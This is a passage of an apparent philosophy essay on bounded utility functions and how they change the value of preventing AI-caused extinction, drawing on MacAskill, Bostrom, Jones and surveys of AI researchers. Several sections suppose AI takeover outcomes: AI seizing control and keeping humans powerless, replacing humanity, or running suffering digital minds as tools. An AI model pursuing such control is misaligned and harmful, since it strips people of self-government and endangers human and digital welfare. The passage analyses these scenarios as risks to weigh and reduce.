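If the lower bound on value is further from zero than the upper bound, some amount of suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for it. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a problem or an attractive feature. The forum post *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* argues that his earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, skips the more basic question of whether any goods can outweigh extreme suffering. Someone who thinks no goods can would reject the assumption,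 built into all these curves, that near zero one good life offsets one bad life.

### Joint and separate addition

A large civilisation would probably contain both good and bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, and some may produce suffering. A bounded view can combine goods g and bads b in two ways. Joint addition subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the utility curve U, giving U(g − b). Separate addition applies the curve to each and then adds the results, giving U(g) + U(−b).

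Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad. The table applies the curves above to their example, with K equal to 1 unit.

| View | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | 5 |
| Joint addition | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Separate addition, symmetric floor | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Separate addition, no floor | −0.09 | 0.83 |

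With joint addition, the larger future is always better because 9 is more than 5. With separate addition and a symmetric floor, the smaller future is better whenever K is below 5 units. In that range, the additional good adds less value because the curve has begun to flatten, but the first unit of bad still counts almost in full. Without a floor, the larger future is worse than extinction when K is 1 unit, even though it contains ten times as much good as bad.

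A very small proportion of suffering can have the same effect in a large future. The next table adds some bad lives to the running example's 10^15 good lives.

| Bad lives | Joint addition | Separate, symmetric floor | Separate, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 10^12 | 0.999 | 0.499 | −0.001 |
| 10^13 | 0.999 | 0.090 | −9 |
| 10^14 | 0.999 | 0.009 | −99 |

If there is one bad life for every thousand good ones, separate addition halves the value of survival if there is a symmetric floor and makes it slightly negative if there isn't. Unlike the infernotopia argument, this doesn't require any chance of a future devoted to suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a more extreme example. They suppose that common-sense utopia achieves at least half of all possible value, and that a civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems but uses one part in 10^22 of its resources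 on bad things. That part amounts to one star system of suffering, so the future achieves less than half of all possible value even with a symmetric floor. The same share of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent.

Humanity's record gives little reason to expect such small proportions. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and think this may outweigh most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. At 20 billion a year, the total reaches 10^12 animals in 50 years, though an animal's suffering may count for less than a bad human life.

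With separate addition, the proportion of good to bad eventually stops mattering. The value of a future with enormous amounts of both approaches 1 − D, which is zero with a symmetric floor and negative with a deeper one. With a deeper floor, a civilisation with a million good lives for every bad one could therefore be worse than extinction if it were large enough. With a shallower floor, any vast mixture would be good even if it was mostly suffering, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call entirely implausible.

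Joint addition avoids giving this much weight to small amounts of suffering, but it makes the future's value depend on a narrow balance between good and bad lives. If 10^15 good lives exactly cancel 10^15 bad ones, the future is as good as extinction. Adding 1% more good lives raises its utility from 0 to 0.91, and adding 1% more bad ones lowers it to −0.91 with a symmetric floor or −10 without one. On the linear view, the same 1% would also decide whether survival was good or bad, but it would change the total by only a hundredth of what all the good lives contribute. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this scale tipping. In their example, goods and bads that fill millions of galaxies cancel out, and one additional utopia around a single star makes the whole future mostly great.

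Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate addition more natural, and they tentatively consider the version without a meaningful floor the least implausible kind of bounded view. With a floor, a little good can justify any further amount of suffering, as on the Saturation View. But without a floor, survival is good in expectation only if the future is almost entirely free of suffering.

### Checking the floor

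A result that favours survival depends on what the utility function does below zero. If the function covers only totals of zero and above, the result assumes that the future won't be worse than extinction. If the function has a floor D times as deep as the ceiling is high, survival is favoured only if the chance of a future near the floor is below 1/(1 + D), assuming that survival otherwise leads close to the ceiling. If there is no floor, the same test works with D replaced by the largest feasible number of bad lives divided by K. On a view that adds goods and bads separately, the suffering within otherwise good futures also counts. Without a floor, such a view can't favour survival if the expected number of bad lives is above K.

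## Placing AI extinction on the curve

An AI catastrophe could leave behind an empty planet, a few people living comfortably under the control of machines, or a civilisation larger than any that humans would have built. These outcomes fall at very different points on a curve of total welfare. Most published estimates of the risk combine several of these outcomes, so we need to place each one on the curve before we can use the estimates.

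### Five outcomes

The word "extinction" is ambiguous. In ordinary speech, humans are extinct once the last one dies, whatever comes afterwards. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the word only if the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include AI.

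The table compares five outcomes with a good human future of 10^15 lives, which has a value of 1. It assumes that K is 10^12 and that nothing else exists. The small human future has a billion people alive at any time for a million years, or 10^13 lives if each lasts a century. All the totals are illustrative.

| Outcome | Total welfare | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|---|
| All valuable life from Earth ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
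| Humans die and AI without experiences spreads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans die and AI with good lives succeeds them | 10^15 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans live on without control in a small, decent future | 10^13 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| AI creates suffering at scale | −10^15 | −1 | −1 with a symmetric floor, about −1,000 with no floor |

If all valuable life from Earth ends, the whole future value N is lost, and U drops from 0.999 to zero. The same is true if AI without experiences replaces us, because it would add nothing to total welfare even if it built, traded and did science across thousands of galaxies.

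Outsiders might be unable to tell such a civilisation from a flourishing one. This uncertainty affects both views equally, since a 50% chance that all the machines have good lives halves the future's expected value on either view. But the views disagree if only some of the machines have good lives. If one in a hundred did, the future would contain 10^13 good lives, worth 0.01 on the linear view and 0.91 on the bounded one.

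If AIs with good lives succeed humanity, N may not shrink at all. The catastrophe then consists mainly of the deaths of everyone alive today, which hardly count on a single curve that covers all of history. The AIs might far outnumber all the humans who could ever live. On the linear view, a civilisation of 10^18 good AI lives is a thousand times better than the human future, so any chance of it above one in 1,000 would justify the certain loss of the human future. On the bounded view, the chance would have to be above 99.9%.

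Some people would reject the idea that AI lives can replace human ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if human values are distinctively important, a future in which digital beings control most of society could lose almost everything worthwhile. People who value variety have another reason to doubt the idea, because AI companies already run many copies of the same model. In the simplified version of the Saturation View described earlier, 10^15 near-copies are worth no more than a million people.

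### The small human future

The two views disagree most about a small human future. On the linear view, people who live on under AI control have lost 99% of what they could have had, and the loss would be greater if N were larger than the modest value in the running example. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. On an unbounded view, they give common-sense utopia an illustrative value of 0.0001 instead of 0.8.

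On the bounded view, the small future keeps 91% of the value of the large one, so ending up with the small future is hard to call an existential catastrophe. People with different utility functions can therefore agree about exactly what AI will do but disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe.

This result requires a low K. The small future is worth at least half as much as the large one only if K is below about 10^13, the number of lives in the small future. With K at 2.5 × 10^17, the figure derived earlier from a billion-year utopia, the small future is worth 0.01 times as much as the large one, as on the linear view. A background of 10^18 lives has the same effect on the standard curve. On the exponential curve 1 − e^(−x/K), with K at 10^12, the small future is worth 0.99995 times as much as the large one, whatever the background.

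A value of 0.91 may also be too high. Total welfare counts self-government only for what people gain from it in their own lives. The value also depends on how long the future lasts. If the AI stopped protecting people after 1,000 years, only 10^10 of them would have lived, and the bounded value would be about 0.01.

The value of this future also depends on what the AI does with the rest of space. Suppose it runs one suffering digital mind for every ten good human lives. If we add goods and bads separately, the value falls to 0.41 with a symmetric floor and to −0.09 without one.

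AI could create suffering on a much larger scale without anyone intending it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future in which people own vast numbers of digital beings and treat them like any other software. An AI that had taken control could also use such beings as tools, and if they can suffer, total welfare could be strongly negative. In the running example, replacing 10^15 good lives with 10^15 bad ones is twice as great a loss as extinction on the linear view and on the symmetric bounded view. If the bounded view has no floor, the loss is about 1,000 times as great as extinction.

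### Displacing other civilisations

An expanding AI might also take space that others would have used. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume in their Milky Way calculation that the remaining galaxies "wouldn't otherwise be used for extremely good ends". Without that assumption, it matters whether humanity's extinction leaves the reachable universe empty or an AI without experiences spreads through it.

Suppose that humanity, if it survived, would create 10^15 good lives in the space it could use, and that after a quiet extinction other civilisations would eventually create 10^14 there. A surviving humanity would keep those civilisations out, and so would an expanding AI. The table gives the loss from each kind of extinction, compared with a good human future.

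| View | Quiet extinction | Expanding AI without experiences | AI loss relative to quiet extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 × 10^14 lives | 10^15 lives | 1.1 times |
| Universe-wide bound, B = 10^18 | 9 × 10^-10 | 10^-9 | 1.1 times |
| Universe-wide bound, B = 0 | 0.009 | 0.999 | 112 times |
| Difference-making bound, displaced lives count | 0.999 | 1.989 | 2 times |
| Difference-making bound, only lives from Earth count | 0.999 | 0.999 | The same |

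The figure is 112 because 10^14 lives are enough to bring an otherwise empty universe to a utility of 0.990, whether or not those lives are human. On this view, human extinction hardly matters if other beings will fill the space, and the AI does harm mainly by preventing them from doing so.

But a civilisation able to settle this region would normally have a home elsewhere. If 10^15 good lives existed elsewhere, the expanding AI would be only 1.2 times as bad as quiet extinction. The extreme figure better fits a species that has not evolved yet, perhaps on Earth, and would have had the region to itself. Even then, the figure would hold only if the species were almost certain to appear. If the chance were only 10%, the AI's expansion would be 1.1 times as bad as quiet extinction.

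People who bound the difference humanity makes must decide whether displaced civilisations are part of that difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill's image of a bubble suggests they aren't. If the baseline is instead a universe in which Earth never produced a civilisation, an expanding AI makes a difference of −10^14 lives. That doubles the loss if utility has a symmetric floor and makes it about 100 times as great if utility has no floor.

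There may be no other civilisations to displace. If one civilisation arises per trillion galaxies on average, there is about a 2% chance that any arise among the 20 billion galaxies humanity could reach, though others might arrive from farther away. Other civilisations might also use the space badly, in which case keeping them out would be good. On the linear view, human expansion would also be a net loss if it displaced civilisations that would have created more welfare than humanity.

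### What researchers have estimated

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the median answer to the general question about the worst outcomes was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

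*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 survey question in which AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question sets no deadline, and any of the five outcomes could fit it. An answer of 10% could mean a 10% chance that AI kills everyone or a 10% chance that it keeps people safe but powerless.

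Which of them is right matters a great deal on the bounded view but hardly at all on the linear view. Suppose the total probability of catastrophe is 10%, and the only possible catastrophes are extinction without a valuable successor and the small human future. The table gives the expected loss as a share of the value of a good human future.

| Chance of extinction | Chance of a small human future | Linear view | Bounded view |
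|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.95% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 9% | 9.91% | 1.81% |

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field's potential, and that different wordings can produce very different answers.

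The same survey's forecasts of AI progress illustrate the problem with wording. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave even odds of this by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds by 2098.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of its questions adopted the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that critics underestimate how robust the survey's methods are, perhaps partly because AI Impacts had earlier described them too briefly.

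Who answers the question matters at least as much. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers put a similar question to their audience, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of this risk, and the organisers had added a phrase about "unimpeded" AI development to the question.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%. These figures are from 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, but they show how widely careful people can disagree about the risk.

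*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer panel, for which the institute chose a different threshold, a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The probability of that event can't be used as an estimate of the chance of losing N, because almost all of a 10^15-life future could still follow if 800 million people died and the rest recovered.

Several researchers have estimated the chance of extinction alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, calls 10% over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also says in International Business Times'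 *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%, without giving a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because Williams's estimate is conditional, it can't be averaged with the others. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk at 10% or more, which he considers "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

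Irving and Nanda spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample.

Paul Christiano, whose argument against unbounded utility appeared earlier, sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (quoted in Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He does not give a probability, and such a loss of control could lead to either extinction or the small human future.

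### The chance of catastrophe and the cut in it

A bounded utility function doesn't discount any of these probabilities. A 10% chance of losing 0.999 units of utility is an expected loss of about 0.1, or 100,000 times the utility of the present benefit b. Even the sceptics' 0.12% would be an expected loss of 1,200 times b if the catastrophe were extinction. Anyone who could remove the whole risk should therefore do so, even if it meant losing a million lives for certain.

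No single actor can do that, so the decision depends on how much of the risk a given effort removes. At the success rate Greaves and MacAskill assumed, the $4 billion that b costs would remove 4% of the risk of an AI catastrophe. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 21,000 on the sceptics' figure, and by one in 250 on the survey's median of 10%. But the success rate may well be lower if the risk is high, because people who think catastrophe is likely often think so because they expect safety work to fail.

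Suppose a programme costs as much as b and cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by a more cautious figure, one in 100,000. If it succeeds, the good human future follows. The table gives the programme's value for two kinds of catastrophe, along with the cut in risk at which it would be exactly as good as b. A value above 1 means the programme is better than b.

| View | Value if it prevents extinction | Break-even cut | Value if it prevents a small human future | Break-even cut |
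|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 × b | 1 in 1 billion | 9,900 × b | 1 in 990 million |
| Bounded, B = 0 | 10 × b | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 × b | 1 in 90,000 |
| Bounded, B = 10^18 | 9,990 × b | 1 in 999 million | 9,890 × b | 1 in 989 million |

If the programme prevents extinction without a valuable successor, it is better than saving the million people on all three views. The margin is smallest on the bounded view without a background, where the ranking would reverse if the programme were less than a tenth as effective as assumed. If the programme instead prevents a small human future, saving the million people is slightly better on that view. On the linear view and the bounded view with a large background, the programme is still better by a factor of almost 10,000.

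A programme would probably prevent some catastrophes of each kind. With no background, the programme is better than b as long as more than about 1% of the catastrophes it averts would have been extinction and the rest would have left small human futures. Someone with this view can therefore support the programme while being very unsure what AI would do to people, provided they give extinction a reasonable share of the probability.

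The results with bounded utility depend on which curve is used. On the exponential curve, preventing extinction is still worth ten times b, with or without a background. But the small human future is so close to the limit on utility that an effort to prevent it would have to reduce its probability by more than two percentage points to be better than b.

The table also treats b as a difference made in isolation. If the bound covers humanity's entire contribution, b counts for less, and the programme is worth about 100 times b when the chance of extinction is 10%. If the 10% is instead the chance of a small human future, preventing that future is worth about 1,100 times b, which reverses the one verdict against the programme.

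People who give no weight to later generations would choose b instead, because the programme falls far short of the one-in-8,000 cut they require.

The same method works for a single donor. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a gift of $10,000 to AI safety cuts the risk by one in ten billion, while the same money spent on bednets saves 2.5 people. With K at 10^12 and no background, the gift to AI safety has 40 times the expected utility of the gift to bednets. Spending $4 billion gives the same ratio, because the reduction in risk and the number of people saved both grow in proportion to the money spent. The bound therefore gives small donors no special reason to avoid long shots, although many would still dislike giving money that will almost certainly make no difference.

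Every version of the decision also assumes that nothing else destroys humanity after the programme succeeds. If there were an even chance that something else soon would, the programme's value would halve, but it would still be about five times b in the closest case involving extinction.

The other is that the programme doesn't make AI-caused suffering more likely. Work that gives an AI some concern for people, but not enough, might lead to a future full of misery instead of extinction. On the linear view, and on the bounded view with a symmetric floor, an added chance of 10^15 bad lives would cancel the benefit only if it were about as large as the one-in-100,000 cut in extinction risk. On a bounded view with no floor and no background, an added chance of one in 100 million would be enough.

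## Weighing survival against a better or faster future

People who care about the long-term future can try to prevent extinction, make a surviving civilisation better, or bring its benefits forward. A bound on total welfare makes extinction a smaller loss relative to a million lives saved today, but it reduces the value of improving an already large future much more. It can therefore strengthen the case for prioritising survival over the other two aims.

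### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed a rule called Maxipok, which tells people pursuing the impartial good to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises. They split an action's effect on expected value into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and V the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If the subscript 0 stands for wasting one's time or money and 1 for the action, the change in expected value is

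(P₁ − P₀) × V₀ + P₁ × (V₁ − V₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from making the surviving future better or worse. Maxipok is a good guide only if the actions that do best overall also do about as well as possible on existential impact.

MacAskill and Assadi think this would be true if futures were dichotomous, meaning that whatever anyone does, the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or close to some very high value. People would also have to be able to change the chance of catastrophe, and the differences in value within each group of futures would have to be tiny compared with the gap between the groups. Improving a future already in the high-value group would then achieve very little.

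Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A low bound supports dichotomy even without this convergence, because very different futures can all have utility close to the limit. On the curve U(x) = x/(x+K) with K at 10^12, every future with more than 9 × 10^12 lives has utility between 0.9 and 1, and every future with fewer than about 10^11 has utility below 0.1.

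But some futures fall in between. At ten billion lives per century, these futures last between about 1,100 and 90,000 years. If humanity faced a 1% chance of extinction every century, nearly 90% of futures would end in that period, and value would not be dichotomous. A low bound supports the premise only if civilisations that survive the next thousand years or so usually last far longer or grow far larger.

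### A world government that prevents extinction

*Beyond Existential Risk* illustrates the problem with Maxipok using a case in which advanced bioweapons allow small terrorist groups to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all times. Maxipok favours the government. On the linear view this is a mistake, because the expected value of the future is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it.

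Suppose that the 5% is a loss of total welfare, and that the future would otherwise contain the running example's 10^15 lives, or 1,000K. With the government, utility is U(950K), or 0.9989. Without it, expected utility is 0.99 × U(1,000K), or 0.9890. The government is therefore the better option on the bounded view. The table splits the result into the two kinds of impact, as a share of the value of the future without the government.

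| View | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +1% | −5% | −4% |
| Bounded, no background | +1% | −0.005% | +0.995% |
| Bounded, B = 10^18 | +1% | −4.995% | −3.995% |

With a background of 10^18 lives, the standard curve is nearly straight, so the bounded view again rejects the government. In general, the standard curve favours the government if N is more than about 4.2(K + B). The exponential curve would still favour the government, because the background makes no difference on that curve.

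Having the government and not having it are almost tied when K is 2.5 × 10^17, the value that came from the judgement about common-sense utopia. If the future is a billion-year utopia with 10^18 lives and no background, utility is 0.7917 with the government and 0.7920 without it. The bound favours the government only for someone who thinks the surviving future would reach at least 81% of all possible value.

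The bounded view also implies much worse trade-offs. With N at 1,000K, it would justify giving up as much as 91% of all future welfare to remove the 1% risk, since 90K lives have a utility of 0.9890. This is timidity applied to public policy. Many people who would hesitate to risk extinction for a larger utopia would still object to losing that much.

The favourable verdict also depends on what the 5% measures. MacAskill and Assadi describe it as a loss of value. If we deduct the 5% from utility after applying the curve, the government is worth about 0.949 and we should reject it on the bounded view. Someone who thinks that freedom matters beyond its effect on welfare might well calculate the loss this way. So might someone who values variety, since a government that permanently reduced diversity could remove whole regions of the space on the Saturation View. If it removed 5% of the regions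 that humanity would have filled, the future would lose 5% of its value however many people lived in the remaining regions.

### Whether a bound rescues the rule

MacAskill and Assadi deny that a bound makes Maxipok a good rule. Two of their reasons are that K has to fall within a limited range and that a large background may make the curve nearly straight. A defender can answer the second reason by using the exponential curve or by bounding only the difference humanity makes.

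They also argue that if value has no lower bound, the values of bad futures could lie anywhere across a huge range below zero, and the best action might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible. Under Maxipok, this improvement doesn't count, because the outcome is a catastrophe either way.

Adding a floor helps less than one might expect. With a symmetric floor and a low K, large futures have values close to −1, 0 or 1. Replacing a terrible future with extinction is then worth as much as replacing extinction with a good future, and replacing a terrible future with a good one is worth twice as much. A rule that counts only the chance of an OK outcome doesn't account for either difference. The world government might also increase the chance of a terrible future, since a dictator could inherit it. With no background, an added chance of about one in 200 would cancel its advantage if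 there is a symmetric floor, and one in 100,000 would be enough if there is no floor.

One reader of the forum version, also titled *Against Maxipok*, doubts that the far future could contain many lives worse than death, because beings who could end their lives would do so. The reader makes an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. This argument covers people who control their own lives, but not farmed animals, or digital minds whose owners could stop them from shutting themselves down.

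They also argue that different groups may divide up the resources of space, so the future's value depends on how much each group controls. They concede that this matters less if value has an upper limit, because a modest share of resources might get close to it, but only if the other groups don't create anything bad. The same reader suggests that if there were a vast number of groups, their differences would average out. Most futures would then have similar totals, and the main task would be to survive until the division. That supports dichotomy, but if the average were bad, survival would be bad as well.

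A second reader thinks that the essay attacks a stronger rule than Bostrom proposed, since he called Maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". This reader prefers a weaker version of dichotomy, in which most ways of permanently locking civilisation out of the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it could have had. Such a lock-in would itself be an existential catastrophe. If utility has a low bound, it would not be, because a lock-in that leaves 10% of the running example's welfare, or 100K lives, still has a utility of 0.990. Both views put nearly all futures into two groups, but they disagree about which group a mediocre permanent regime belongs in, and so about whether preventing it should be a priority.

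*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends replacing Maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which it defines as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of life from Earth by at least 0.1%. Its examples include the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place when advanced AI arrives. It argues that such decisions could have permanent effects, because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely and whoever first settles a star system might be able to defend it for good.

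On the bounded curve with N at 1,000K and no background, no improvement to an already good future could reach that threshold. The added value would approach K/N, which is exactly 0.1%, only as the number of lives approached infinity. Making the future 5% larger would be worth only as much as cutting the probability of extinction by about one in 21,000. The work could still matter a great deal on this view if it prevented extinction or large-scale suffering.

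Maxipok may have a practical advantage whether or not value is bounded. A third reader observes that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

### Growth at the risk of extinction

Advanced AI might make people much richer, but it might also kill them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. He also uses a bounded function, but it limits only what consumption can add to one person's life in a year. The total across people and years has no limit.

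In Jones's first model, consumption per person grows by 10% for every year that society uses the AI, and each year also carries a 1% chance of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk take effect at once, and survivors keep the new level of consumption forever. Dead people have a utility of zero. He estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption. He calls this ratio v. Society should use the AI until v rises to the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is 10.

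The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones writes the utility of consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures the curvature and ū is a constant. If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū. If γ equals 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, which has no limit.

With logarithmic utility, v reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold, so society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% total risk of extinction. These answers depend heavily on the annual risk, which Jones made up for illustration. If that risk is 2%, the ratio of growth to risk is only 5, and society shouldn't use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

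The second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lifespans double | Infinite consumption, lifespans double |
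|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing. It is a form of fanaticism about consumption, and bounding utility removes it.

### The limit on what riches can justify

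A short calculation shows why the figures for infinite consumption are so low when utility is bounded. Measure consumption so that today's level is 1, and leave out any growth that would happen without AI. A year of life today then has a utility of v, which equals ū − 1/(γ − 1). With infinite consumption its utility is ū, or v + 1/(γ − 1). An extinction risk of δ is worth taking if

(1 − δ) × (v + 1/(γ − 1)) > v,

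which means

δ < 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v).

With v at 6, the limit is 14.3% for γ = 2 and 7.7% for γ = 3. At γ = 2, infinite riches raise the utility of a year from 6 to only 7, so nobody should risk more than a seventh of all the years at stake to get them. (A forum post extending the model, *The AI Dilemma*, gives the ceilings as 7 and 6.5 years of present consumption.)

Jones's own figures of 7.1% and 2.6% are lower because ordinary growth would make people richer anyway, so the AI only gets them close to the ceiling on utility sooner. The less one discounts the future, the less getting there sooner is worth compared with what extinction would destroy. If the effective discount rate falls to zero and AI doesn't lengthen lives, no risk is worth taking, even for infinite consumption.

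The assumption about curvature has weak support for this purpose. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also prefer a bounded function and say that most estimates of individual risk aversion favour one. But they warn that nobody knows whether the way individuals spread consumption over their lives is a guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. In an April 2026 version of the paper, they consider cases in which AI takes control and people die out later, for example because the side effects of growth build up. They find that a benevolent planner with bounded utility would pay a great deal to reduce the risk and might not develop the AI at all if some risk remained. With unbounded utility, the planner may accept the gamble but would still pay a remarkable amount to make it safer.

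### Longer lives and a bound on the total

The last two columns of Jones's table assume that AI also halves the death rate, which raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2 and growth is 10%. In the model, an additional year of life is worth as much as any other year, so the ceiling on utility from consumption doesn't limit the value of longer lives. Jones gives a simpler example with no discounting, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. This doubles both the population and total welfare, so a utilitarian should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction.

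A bound on total welfare leads to a very different answer. Suppose AI would multiply the welfare of the whole future by a. On the linear view, the greatest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/a. On the standard curve with no background, it is

(1 − 1/a) × K/(N + K).

The second factor is 1/1,001 in the running example. The table applies it to Jones's doubled lifespans and to infinite consumption with γ = 2, again leaving out ordinary growth.

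| Benefit for the whole future | Total welfare unbounded | Total bounded, B = 0 | Total bounded, B = 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 14.3% | 0.014% | 14.3% |
| Lifespans double | 50% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

If the utility of consumption is bounded, getting richer is a poor reason to risk extinction, but living longer is still a good one. If the value of total welfare has a low bound, neither is a good reason, unless there is a great deal of welfare elsewhere. The two bounds need separate justifications, because observing that an extra dollar means less to the rich gives no reason to think that an extra happy person adds less value when the population is already large.

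### Spending on safety

Society may be able to reduce the risk before taking the gamble. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates what that would be worth to people alive now. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average income.

In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with varying assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, when the risk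 was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

A bound on total welfare would hardly affect these results, since they count only people alive now. When Jones adds a future population only as large as today's, the amount in the main case rises to 29.5% of GDP. This still gives the future much less weight than the low bound in the running example, under which losing the whole future is about 126 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

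### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, which seems a surprising conclusion from the inventor of Maxipok. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

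These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that people should often wait while safety research reduces the risk, usually for a few years at most. The wait is shorter if safety research progresses very fast, because a short delay is enough, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Discounting later years of life generally lengthens the wait, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

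The high limits come from leaving out future people and treating additional years of life as almost unlimited in value. Someone could reject the second assumption without caring about future generations. If the value of a lifespan followed the standard curve and reached half its upper bound at 40 years, 1,400 guaranteed years would be worth less than twice as much as 40 guaranteed years, and the acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%.

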